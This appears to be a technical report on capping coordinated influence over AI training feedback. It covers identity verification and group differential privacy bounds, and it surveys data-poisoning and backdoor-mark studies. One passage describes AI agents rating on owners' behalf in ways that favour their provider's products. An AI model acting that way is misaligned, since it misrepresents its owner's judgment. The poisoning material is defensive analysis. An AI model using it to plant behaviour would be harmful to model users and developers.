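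A platform may not have to check everybody. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes looking at the votes first and then checking only whether certain subsets of them came from different people. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, confirming that 41 of A's votes came from 41 different people is enough to show that fake accounts did not decide the result. This saves effort and spares many people an intrusive check. The method is harder to apply to a system that takes in ratings continuously, because there is no final count to base the check on.

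### Personhood credentials

The methods above tend to reveal too much or prove too little. Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials as a way to verify that a user is a distinct person without identifying them. A credential is digital evidence that a person keeps on a phone or another device. A government or other trusted organization could issue it based on documents, biometrics or social connections.

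The design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace how that person uses it, even if the issuer and the platforms pool their records.

A person first enrols with the issuer, which checks that it has not given them a credential before. When the person later joins a platform, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The platform learns that the user holds a valid credential and receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that platform. If the person tries to open a second account, for example after being banned for cheating, the platform can recognize them by their pseudonym. Each platform receives a different pseudonym, so platforms cannot use it to link a person's accounts.

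This scheme is close to what an influence cap needs, because the platform can limit ratings per credential without learning who anyone is. It relies on AI systems being unable to enrol in person or forge the cryptography, rather than on telling human writing or behaviour from a machine's, which becomes harder as AI improves.

However, the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single organization controls access. If a platform accepts five issuers, one person could use five credentials to open five accounts, and the privacy protections make this hard for the platform to notice. The designer should either multiply the number of people in a possible coalition by five to estimate how many accounts it could open, or accept fewer issuers and exclude more people.

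The system also depends on the issuer's honesty. A corrupt official could sell credentials, and a government that runs influence campaigns could issue them to people who do not exist. These credentials would still pass the cryptographic checks. Adler and colleagues write that any design has to limit the power of issuers, provide fair access, protect free expression, and resist attack and error.

### World ID and state wallets in 2026

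The best-known attempt at a worldwide system is World ID, from a project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises. According to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, the system encrypts the resulting record so that the company cannot read it, and keeps no central database of individuals. To prove their identity later, users point their phone camera at themselves and an app compares the image with the encrypted record.

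Companies have been adopting World's proof-of-human system. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reported in July that the project had raised money to expand the system's use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Several financial firms, including Bain Capital, signed up in October. World's identity app is available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to get proof that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

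*Точна причина невідома* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2 percent of the project's original goal of a billion. It suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data or travel to a verification site. The company behind the project began laying off staff in June. Some governments have temporarily banned its operations or opened investigations over privacy and data security.

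The 18 million people who hold World IDs are about 0.2 percent of the world's population. If a platform's 100,000 contributors held them at that rate, accepting ratings only from holders would leave about 220 contributors. Seven people could then shift the mean by 0.03. A strict requirement can therefore keep out every fake account and still make the system easier for a coalition of real people to capture.

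State wallets could eventually reach many more people. The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold digital versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences, confirmed by state registers. Member states were supposed to introduce it by 24 December 2026, but in September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By early December, a senior Latvian official was saying practically no country would meet it and the launch was likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the requirements for certifying wallets.

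Residents will not have to use the wallet, so a platform that required it would lose everyone who opted out, as well as contributors from outside the EU. The platform also can't tell from proof of a valid identity card whether the user already has an account. To check, it needs either a number that identifies the person or a pseudonym of the kind that personhood credentials provide. National electronic identity cards have generally served other purposes. Adler and colleagues give the example of Estonia's card, which lets people sign contracts online without hiding their identity.

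### Rented accounts and AI agents

An attacker can get credentials without deceiving the issuer, by buying or renting them from real people who enrolled honestly. The price of an identity then depends on what holders will accept and has little to do with how hard it is to fake an iris or a passport. Somebody who never meant to rate chatbot responses loses almost nothing by letting a stranger do it in their name. If enough people would accept $5, the 3,093 accounts in the earlier example would cost about $15,500, and the attack would be profitable.

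The standard reply is to make credential holders verify themselves again periodically. Adler and colleagues include expiry or regular re-authentication in their definition of a personhood credential, so that a buyer eventually loses access. World can do this by comparing a live camera image with the original record. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes the company's new tools for banks as combining credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera. If a three-month campaign needs one check a month and credential owners want $2 for each check, the price per credential rises from $5 to $11 and the attack costs about $34,000, which is more than it is worth.

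More frequent checks raise the price further, but honest contributors have to go through them too, and some will stop rating. The checks also can't show who chose the rating. An owner can look into the camera and then give whatever rating the buyer asks for. The buyer is then hiring a rater rather than renting an account, and no identity check will detect it.

The permanent pseudonym gives some extra protection, because an owner banned for taking part in a campaign can't open another account. This risk will lead owners to ask for more money to take part, but only if they value their access and the platform can recognize the campaign.

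A busy person might in good faith ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, to rate responses for them. EconoTimes reported in October that World has outlined possible checks for agents that act for a person. A check of this kind can tie an agent to one credential, so that a thousand agents working for one person still share that person's single allowance.

Limiting each person to one account solves the counting problem, but an AI agent may rate responses that the account's owner has never seen. If 1,000 people leave their ratings to agents from the same company, and those agents all favor that company's products, the mean rating shifts as if the owners had coordinated, even though every account is real and no one agreed to a plan. A platform could require owners to confirm each rating themselves, though many would probably confirm without looking. It could also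 label ratings that come from agents and treat those from one provider as a single source, but an agent with access to its owner's account may be hard to tell from the owner.

### When everyone is real

Designers of voting systems often assume that no one is using fake identities. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) makes this assumption for quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that favours projects with many donors. Even if the assumption holds, participants can still work together.

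*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from quadratic voting, in which a project's support is the sum of the square roots of the tokens that each voter gives it. Someone who gives 100 tokens adds 10 to a project's support. Splitting them evenly among 100 false identities would add 100, so the system needs to verify its voters. Even with perfect verification, two real people with one account and 100 tokens each can increase their influence by working together. If they favour different projects and each gives 50 tokens to each project, both projects get 2 × √50, or about 14.1, which is 41 percent more than the 10 each would get if the two voted separately.

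Coalitions of real people don't need a trick like this to move a mean rating. The 2,600 recruits and volunteers in the earlier example would all pass a perfect check, and together they could still move the mean by 0.052.

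## Computing a group's maximum influence from a differential privacy guarantee

If the cap is a differential privacy guarantee, a designer can calculate a limit on how much influence a coalition of real people can have. A guarantee for one contributor, with parameters ε and δ, implies a weaker guarantee, called group privacy, for any k contributors. Group privacy limits how likely a coalition can make any outcome, whatever its members submit.

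### Changing one contributor at a time

The simplest case is pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. Let d₀ be the dataset in which everyone reports honestly, and d_k the dataset in which k coalition members submit what their plan requires. Now imagine a chain of datasets from d₀ to d_k in which each differs from the previous one in a single member's data. The guarantee for one contributor applies to every link, so for any set S of outcomes

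Pr[M(d₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S]

Pr[M(d₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S]

and, after k links,

Pr[M(d_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S].

The members don't have to act one after another. The datasets in the middle of the chain are only a way of counting.

Suppose that, on honest data, the random noise in training gives a 1 percent chance of producing a model that favours a certain company's product. With ε = 0.1, ten people can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent, 30 people to 20 percent and 46 people to 99 percent. For 47 people the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance. With ε = 2, one person can raise it to at most 7.4 percent and two people to 55 percent. For three people the formula gives 403 percent.

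The same calculation covers attempts to remove good behaviour. If training on honest data produces a model that refuses some dangerous request 99 times in 100, it fails to refuse 1 percent of the time, and 30 people could raise that to 20 percent. The ceiling also holds for later uses of the model, such as answering a user's question. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves that further processing can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the contributors' data again.

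The group size at which the e^(kε) bound stops being useful depends on ε and the outcome's initial probability. This table gives the smallest group for which the bound reaches 100 percent.

| Chance on honest data | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 461 | 47 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 691 | 70 | 7 | 4 |
| One in a million | 1,382 | 139 | 14 | 7 |

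A slightly better ceiling comes from applying the guarantee to the outcome's failure to happen. If an outcome has probability p, it fails to happen with probability 1 − p, and one person can shrink that by a factor of e^ε at most. One person can therefore raise p to at most

min{e^ε · p, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p)}.

Repeating this step k times gives the ceiling for a group of k people. The ceiling grows exponentially at first, as before. Once p passes 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 47 percent at ε = 0.1, the second expression applies and the ceiling levels off towards 100 percent. It is now 75 percent for 46 people, instead of 99, and 94 percent for 60 people. With ε = 2, the ceiling for three people is already 94 percent, so the bound is nearly vacuous.

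No general formula for pure differential privacy can improve on this limit. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, studied how strongly a model can memorize a text that occurs k times in its training data, and constructed a procedure that reaches the limit. It counts the copies and answers "yes" as often as the guarantee permits for that count. They also calculated that, for even k, an outcome's probability can rise by at most 1 − e^(−kε/2), which is 78 percentage points for 30 people at ε = 0.1. Those 30 people could raise an outcome's probability from about 11 percent to 89 percent, but they could raise a 1 percent probability only to 20 percent. A designer who checks only very rare outcomes will therefore underestimate the group's influence.

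A ceiling above 100 percent places no limit on a group, but it doesn't show that the group will succeed. A procedure that ignores its contributors and always outputs the same model satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.1. A group of 47 people has no influence on that procedure, yet the formula still gives them a ceiling above 100 percent, because it has to hold for every procedure with the same ε, including the one a group can influence most. To learn what a coalition can do to a particular trained model, the designer has to analyse or test that model's training.

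### How the allowance δ grows

Most private training has a small δ as well. Each link in the chain then multiplies the probability by e^ε and adds δ, and later links multiply the δ that earlier links added. If p is the chance on honest data, the ceiling after two links is e^(2ε)p + e^ε δ + δ. After k links it is

e^(kε)p + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = e^(kε)p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is the form that Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, give for the standard conversion.

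With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the added term is only 0.000016 for ten people and 0.0009 for 46. For 100 people it is about 0.2, so an outcome that could never happen on honest data might happen one time in five. At 116 people the term exceeds 1, and the bound no longer limits the probability of any outcome. According to Bun and Steinke (2016) in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, the guarantee generally breaks down at a group size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 138 here.

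Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in a paper also called *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, described this as a "troubling exponential increase" in the probability of failure. Designers can offset it by starting from a much smaller δ. To keep the allowance for 100 people at one in a million, they would have to set the δ for one person at about five in a trillion.

Some software and papers use the simpler expression kδe^(kε), which is valid but looser. For 100 people it gives 2.2 instead of 0.2, so a designer who relies on it would wrongly conclude that the guarantee no longer limits the group's influence at all.

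### Exact bounds for Gaussian noise

The numbers ε and δ leave out most of what is known about a procedure. Many systems add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and a designer can calculate the group's influence on these systems directly.

Dong and colleagues describe such noise with one number, μ. For a noisy mean, it is the largest shift one person can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One person can then raise an outcome's probability from p to at most

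Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Applying this k times adds μ once for each person, so a group of k has kμ in place of μ.

For the noisy mean of 100,000 ratings in the earlier example, μ is 0.00002/0.001, or 0.02. The next table shows how far a group could raise the probability of an outcome that has a 1 percent chance on honest data. The middle column is calculated from ε and δ alone, and the last column is calculated from the noise distribution.

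| Coalition size k | Ceiling from ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 | Ceiling from μ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 46 | 75% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same system. A designer who had only the published ε and δ would think that 46 people could probably get their way, but their chance of doing so is at most 8 percent. In this simple case, a coalition can reach the limits in the last column. For example, suppose the noisy mean has a 1 percent chance of exceeding some threshold when everyone rates honestly. If 100 people who would have rated the response −1 all rate it 1, that chance rises to 37 percent.

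Bun and Steinke introduced zero-concentrated differential privacy, another way to keep track of Gaussian noise. It uses Rényi divergence, D_α, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A higher order α gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under one distribution than under the other. A procedure has parameter ρ if, when one person's data changes, the divergence between its output distributions is at most ρα for every α above 1. When the data of a group of k people changes, ρ becomes k²ρ.

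The proof again changes one person at a time, but divergences of the same order don't simply add up along the chain. Bun and Steinke show that, for distributions P, R and Q,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ [kα/(kα − 1)] · D_β(P‖R) + D_(kα)(R‖Q), with β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

Let R be the result after k − 1 people have changed their data, and suppose the rule holds for k − 1 people. The first term is then at most k(k − 1)ρα. The last person's change adds at most kρα, because the inequality uses order kα for that step instead of α. The total is at most k²ρα, and Gaussian noise reaches this limit exactly.

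Bun and Steinke convert ρ back to the usual parameters, ε and δ, with the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). In the rating example, ρ = μ²/2 = 0.0002 for one person, which gives an ε of 0.096 at δ = 0.00001. For 100 people at the same δ, ρ is 2 and ε is 11.6. The general conversion gives a smaller ε of 10, but its δ exceeds 2, so it sets no limit on the group's influence.

The parameters ε (in the pure case) and μ grow in proportion to group size k, while ρ grows with k² because it is proportional to the square of μ. But ε is an exponent in the formula for probabilities, so the ceiling on a rare outcome's probability grows exponentially with k. At ε = 0.1, each extra member multiplies that ceiling by about 1.105, so every seven extra members roughly double it. Saying that "privacy loss grows linearly with group size" can therefore be much more reassuring than it should be.

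Influence also grows when the same people contribute to several updates of a model, because the values of ρ for those updates add up. Doubling the number of updates doubles ρ, while doubling the size of the coalition quadruples it.

### People with many examples

These formulas give the right answer only if k counts the same units the guarantee covers. If the guarantee covers single training examples, ten people with 50 examples each are a group of 500. At ε = 0.1 per example, even one of these people acting alone has enough examples to push the simple ceiling on an otherwise 1 percent likely outcome above 100 percent, where it no longer limits anything.

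Google's VaultGemma model has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 that covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. One long article can fill three sequences, and three changes at ε = 2 are enough to make the general bound nearly vacuous. The model's training used Gaussian noise, so an analysis of that noise could give a lower ceiling, but the published ε alone offers little protection against a single prolific writer.

One remedy is to limit how many records each person may contribute and treat those records as a group. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) considers keeping up to K records per user, which changes the privacy parameter for each user from μ to Kμ. For a coalition of k users, the parameter is then kKμ. If K is 5 and μ is 0.02 per record, 20 people have as much potential influence as 100 people with one record each.

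A designer can also combine each person's examples before applying the cap. In an experiment on the Enron emails, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) averages the loss over the examples sampled from each user, computes one gradient (the direction and size of the proposed change) from that average, and clips the gradient. Someone with 1,000 emails therefore has the same maximum influence on an update as someone with ten. The guarantee then covers a whole user, so k is the number of people in the group.

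The ceiling also depends on what the guarantee counts as a single change. Some guarantees compare datasets that differ because one person has joined or left. Under these guarantees, replacing someone's data counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) points out. Fifteen new accounts therefore count as a group of 15, but 15 existing contributors who switch from honest to planned ratings count as a group of 30. At ε = 0.1, the ceiling for the 1 percent outcome is 4.5 percent with the new accounts and 20 percent with the contributors who switch.

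### Random batches

Training usually runs in many rounds, each on a small random batch of the data, so most members of a coalition are absent from any given batch. If each of 100 members enters a batch with probability q = 0.01, a batch contains one member on average, and fewer than 2 percent of batches contain more than three. The noise in a round then has to mask the influence of only a few members rather than all 100.

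Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, as a multiple of one person's largest contribution. For one round, the divergence of order α is at most

[1/(α − 1)] · ln Σⱼ Pr[j members in the batch] · exp(α(α − 1)j²/(2σ²)),

where j runs from 0 to k. With σ = 10 and α = 2, a group of 100 has a divergence of 100 if everyone takes part in the round. With 1 percent sampling it is about 0.02. Over 2,000 rounds the total comes to about 41, which is no longer small, though it would be 200,000 if everyone took part every time.

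In several practical settings, their analysis gave the same group guarantee with less than a tenth of the noise that a standard conversion required. The bound assumes that the system selects each record independently with the same probability. It wouldn't apply if coalition members could choose when to take part, as they might when phones volunteer for training, because they could all try to enter the same batch.

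Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians Mechanisms*, calculated exact guarantees for training with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise. The test case had 50,000 images and 2,000 rounds, and each image had a 1 percent chance of entering a given batch. For a group of k images, ε stayed close to k times the ε for one image, even when the group's ε reached about 50. The general conversion, which must allow for the growth of δ, gave ε values that rose exponentially.

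With the noise multiplier at 1, the widely used library TensorFlow Privacy reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. To get a δ of one in a million for the group, the library had to start with a far smaller δ for one image, which made the calculation numerically unstable. Ganesh's method gave a finite answer for the same training run. A designer who sees an infinite ε should check how the software computed it before concluding that the cap has failed.

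Even so, a finite ε isn't necessarily useful. At ε = 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the simple ceiling places no meaningful limit on any outcome that matters. Ganesh's bound is exact for someone who sees the model after every round. Ganesh conjectures that, for most neural networks, assuming the person sees only the final model would tighten the bound little or not at all.

### Noise on each person's device

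Some systems have each person's device add noise before it sends anything to the server. In this arrangement, called local differential privacy, a group's ε grows roughly with √k instead of k. Bun, Nelson and Stemmer (2017), in *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy*, prove that if each person's report satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, a group of k has a guarantee with

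ε′ = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

for any δ the designer chooses. The devices draw their noise independently. A single report can shift the logarithm of an outcome's probability by up to ε, but the average shift is at most ε²/2, and k independent reports are very unlikely to all come out near the maximum.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε′ for 1,000 people is about 22, compared with 100 under the simple formula. For groups of 30 or fewer, the simple formula is tighter. With ε′, the simple ceiling on a 1 percent outcome reaches 100 percent at 67 people instead of 47, so the improvement is modest where a designer is most likely to need it. Local noise also makes results much less accurate. With n contributors, the error in a count grows with √n, while a trusted server can add noise that doesn't grow with n.

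The √k result assumes that coalition members lie about their data but still let their devices add the noise. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that members who tamper with the messages can do far more damage. An honest message contains very little information about its sender's data, so the server has to magnify small differences between messages to learn anything, which also magnifies the effect of tampered messages.

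Suppose users answer a yes-or-no question and each device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise the opposite. At ε = 0.1, a device sends the true answer only 52.5 percent of the time, and the server multiplies the result by about 20 to correct for the noise. Someone who bypasses the noise and always sends "yes" counts as much as about 20 honest users whose answer is yes, so a coalition of 100 could have the weight of about 2,000. The paper suggests checking that devices run the right software. Without that check, local noise can increase a coalition's influence instead of limiting it.

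### Larger groups in a histogram

*Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026) studies histograms, which count how many people fall into each of several cells. If the published counts are allowed to be less exact for larger cells, each person in a large cell can have stronger privacy. One person's privacy loss in a cell of n people, measured by ρ, can shrink in proportion to 1/n².

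The "groups" here are the cells, and the guarantee covers one person joining or leaving a cell. Fitzsimons distinguishes this from group privacy, which covers several changed records. If the published count may be off by about 10 percent on average, one person joining a cell of 1,000 shifts the result by about 0.016 standard deviations of the noise on the method's logarithmic scale. A coalition of 100 new members shifts it by 1.5 standard deviations, and a coalition of 1,000 shifts it by 11. Members of a large cell have better individual privacy, but they can still change its count by acting together.

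### Working backwards from the size of the coalition

A designer who has already chosen k can use the formulas to solve for ε. Suppose a coalition of 2,600 must not be able to raise the probability of an outcome from 1 percent to more than 2.7 percent. Under pure differential privacy, kε can be at most 1, so ε can be at most about 0.0004. Dong and colleagues find that when ε is small, the group guarantee depends almost entirely on the product kε, so withstanding a coalition ten times as large requires an ε about a tenth as large.

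Starting from Gaussian noise gives a less demanding requirement, but the mean of 100,000 ratings would still need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is 130 times the earlier figure. If each response's mean gets its own noise of that size, two responses whose true means differ by 0.1 come out in the wrong order 29 percent of the time. The coalition also still shifts the mean by 0.052 on average, although that shift is small compared with the random variation in the result.

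Bun and Steinke observe that strong group privacy reduces usefulness because it hides information about large parts of the population as well as about individuals. The formulas do not depend on why people's data changed. A guarantee that holds the campaign to 2.7 percent would place the same limit on 2,600 speakers of a small language who submit corrections to the way a model translates it.

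## Clipping and noise during training when many contributors push the same way

Developers commonly train private models with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds clipping and noise to each step of ordinary training. A coalition can push the model at every step, so its influence depends on how far it can push in one step and on the number of steps.

### One training step

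In each step, the training software does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of b examples and computes each example's gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters θ that would increase its error on that example fastest.
2. It clips every gradient to a maximum length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
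5. It divides the result by b, multiplies it by a step size η and subtracts it from θ.

As a formula, the step is

θ_new = θ − (η/b) · [clip(g₁, C) + … + clip(g_b, C) + noise].

Suppose each contributor supplies one example and k coalition members are in the batch. If their gradients all have length C and point the same way, they shift the sum by kC. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of σC, however many people agree. The shift is therefore k/σ times the standard deviation of the noise.

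With a clipping limit of C = 2 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the noise along any direction has a standard deviation of 2. It cancels or reverses one member's push of length 2 about 16 percent of the time. Ten members pushing the same way produce a combined push of length 20, which the noise could cancel only by landing ten standard deviations in the opposite direction. Lowering C to 1 halves both the push and the noise, so the ratio between them stays at ten. Raising σ to 10 would reduce the ratio to one, but everyone's contributions would then be subject to ten times as much noise.

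In a large model, the noise can protect less than its total size suggests. With a million parameters, the whole noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as its part along any one direction, including the one the coalition is pushing in. Almost all of the noise makes the model worse in general without offsetting the coalition's push.

Honest contributors can cancel most of a coalition's push. Suppose ten people in a batch of 1,000 each push the same way with the full clipping limit, C, for a total of 10C. If the other 990 each push back with 1 percent of C on average, they cancel 9.9C of that. They will do so only if their own data bears on the coalition's topic, and for a rare phrase it usually doesn't.

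### How the push builds up

The software draws new noise at every step, so the noise partly cancels over a training run, while pushes in the same direction add up. After T steps the total noise has grown by a factor of √T and the total push by a factor of T. If each contributor has a chance q of entering a batch, the push over the whole run is roughly

qk√T/σ

times the noise. With 2,000 steps, a 1 percent chance of entering each batch and σ = 1, this ratio is 0.45 for one contributor, 4.5 for ten and 45 for 100. The coalition of 100 has only one member in a typical batch, so its push in a single step is about as large as the noise.

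This estimate assumes that members' gradients keep their full length and direction. In practice, the gradients shrink as the model learns from the coalition's examples, because its error on them falls. A variant called automatic clipping, which divides each gradient by roughly its own length, would largely offset this shrinkage because it also scales up short gradients.

### A lower bound on the coalition's success

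Solanki and colleagues proved a bound for coalitions that want to move a model from its starting parameters θ₀ to a target θ*. They define success after T steps, S_T, as minus the distance that remains, so a perfect result is 0. With probability at least 1 − p,

S_T ≥ −(1 − ηB)^T · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ − (σC/b) · Γ · Δ,

where Γ = (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B and Δ = √d + √(2 ln(1/p)). Here d is the number of parameters, b is the smallest batch size in the run, and B is the strength of the coalition's pull, which grows with its share of the data.

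The first part is the contraction term. At each step, the coalition closes a fraction ηB of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 1 percent, 37 percent of the distance remains after 100 steps. A coalition twice as large closes about 2 percent per step and leaves 13 percent after the same number of steps.

The second part is the privacy penalty, which comes from the noise and rises in proportion to σ. Over a long run Γ approaches 1/B, so doubling the coalition's pull also halves the penalty. A larger clipping size C lets members pull harder but also adds more noise.

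The proof adds up the lengths of the noise vectors as if they all pointed away from the target. Independent noise partly cancels, so the real penalty is smaller, by a factor of about 14 over a long run in the 1 percent example. The √d in the penalty comes from measuring distance across all the parameters. It may also overstate the protection, because a coalition may need to move the model in only a few directions to plant one false claim.

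This theorem gives a lower bound on what a coalition can achieve under favourable conditions, so a designer can't use it as a cap, and a large penalty doesn't show that the coalition will fail. The conditions require the coalition to choose new data at every step to cancel out the ordinary gradients, and to know how the firm clips. People who submit a few ratings and leave can't meet them.

### Experiments on four datasets

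Solanki and colleagues then trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the résumés that Hardt and colleagues had used, and a bank's records of which clients took out a deposit. The coalition controlled a share of the training examples, marked them and gave them all the same label. On images, the mark was a small patch or a faint grid of altered pixels. On résumés, it was the same dash as in the earlier experiment, and in the bank records it was a fixed amount added to one field.

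*Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy* (Solanki, 2025) describes a design with 1,026 trained models for each dataset and type of mark, and with coalitions of up to 51 percent of the data. The privacy setting ε ranged from 1 to 15, with δ at 10⁻⁵. The aim was to find the critical mass for each setting, meaning the coalition size at which the model gave nearly every marked test example the coalition's label.

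The critical mass rose as ε fell on all four datasets, whichever clipping size C the firm used. *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, by Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, reports that without privacy a coalition needed only about 0.1 percent of the digit data, or about 50 of 50,000 training images. Private training required more, and a smaller C raised the number further. The coalition sizes in the 1,026-model design were three percentage points apart, too far apart to distinguish a critical mass of 0.5 percent from one of 3 percent.

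The formal guarantee doesn't explain this rise. At ε = 1, the simple group bound no longer limits an outcome with a 1 percent chance once five examples are involved, yet attacking even the unprotected digit model took about 50. The extra resistance has therefore been shown only by experiment, for particular marks, and a cleverer mark could weaken it. On CIFAR-10, the grid needed a substantially smaller coalition than the patch, although the two also changed the pixels by different amounts.

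Private training also made most of the models less accurate. In this table, "small C" is the 25th percentile of gradient lengths early in ordinary training, and "large C" is the 75th.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15, small C | ε = 1, small C | ε = 1, large C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% | 73% | 57% | 29% |
| MNIST digits | 100% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
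| Bank records | 82% | 83% | 83% | 74% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't both shut coalitions out and keep a competitive model. The photographs best support this conclusion, since accuracy on them fell by 29 points at ε = 1 even with the better clipping size. The résumés and bank records support it less well, because with a small C, tightening ε from 15 to 1 raised the critical mass without visibly reducing accuracy. A firm with a similar task that already trains privately could make things harder for coalitions with almost no loss of accuracy, though a large enough coalition would still succeed.

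Stronger privacy might also make coalitions larger. In the cost model of Solanki and colleagues, a higher ε helps the coalition's signal get through but makes its members easier to identify. They suggest people may be more willing to join if they think the noise hides their part. An estimate of k based on a platform without privacy could then be too low.

Training for fairness can help the coalition. The study with the 0.1 percent figure also tested group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to improve on whichever group it handles worst. On a dataset of bird photographs, a coalition needed a smaller share of the data than under ordinary training, because this method makes the model more sensitive to small groups. A designer who combines such a method with an influence cap should measure the critical mass again.

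### Earlier work on poisoned data

Security researchers had already studied the same problem as data poisoning, in which an attacker changes training examples to control the model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that differentially private training resists an attacker who can change only a few examples, but protects less as the attacker changes more.

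An attacker tries to reduce a loss, such as the distance between the trained model and the attacker's target, averaged over the training noise. Under pure differential privacy, changing k examples can't reduce this loss to less than e^(−kε) times its original value. To divide the loss by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε examples. At ε = 0.1, halving the loss takes at least seven examples and cutting it by 90 percent takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are one and three.

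With pure differential privacy, the cost can never reach zero, but a positive δ removes this guarantee. For example, if the cost starts at half its maximum, ε is 0.1 and δ is 10⁻⁵, the bound allows a cost of zero once the attacker can change 86 examples.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two older kinds of private training, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished model instead of to each step. The attacker knew all the training data and the noise distribution, but not the noise drawn. The attack picked k examples and adjusted them repeatedly to lower the expected cost. It worked when k was large enough, but it did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Private training may protect better than the bound suggests, or stronger attacks may exist. A designer who assumes the first explanation is relying on protection that hasn't been proven.

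### Certifying that an answer will not change

Later work used group privacy to prove that a model's answer to a particular input would stay the same no matter what any k contributors did. Such a proof is called a certificate. The answer has to come from a fixed set of labels, so for a chatbot, the answer might be whether it refuses a given request.

Imagine training the model many times with new noise each time. The winning label comes out in a share p₁ of the runs and the runner-up in a share p₂. Under pure differential privacy, a coalition of k can lower p₁ to e^(−kε)p₁ at worst and raise p₂ to e^(kε)p₂ at most. The winner is therefore safe as long as

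k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

If the labels come out 90 and 10 percent of the time, the prediction is certified against up to ten people at ε = 0.1 and one person at ε = 1.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to whole users in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. The attackers control their own devices and can send any update, so the certificate holds for every kind of attack by up to k users, provided that the server honestly clips the updates and adds the noise.

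Certificates for predictions were strongest at a moderate level of privacy. More noise lowers ε but also makes the winning label less consistent. Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the certified number from five people to ten if the split stays at 90 to 10. If the extra noise narrows the split to 60 to 40, the certified number falls to two. It also fell when users' data differed more from one another, because the model was less accurate.

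Xie and colleagues also took Ma and colleagues' limit on how close an attacker can get to its goal and extended it to groups of users. This guarantee always improved with stronger privacy, but it covers only the attackers' distance from their goal, and a model too noisy to be useful can also keep them far from it.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) got larger robustness certificates in *Enhancing the Antidote* by analyzing more closely how random batches and Gaussian noise protect a group. Their method covers examples that an attacker adds, deletes or changes. In tests on three image datasets, it certified robustness to more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods.

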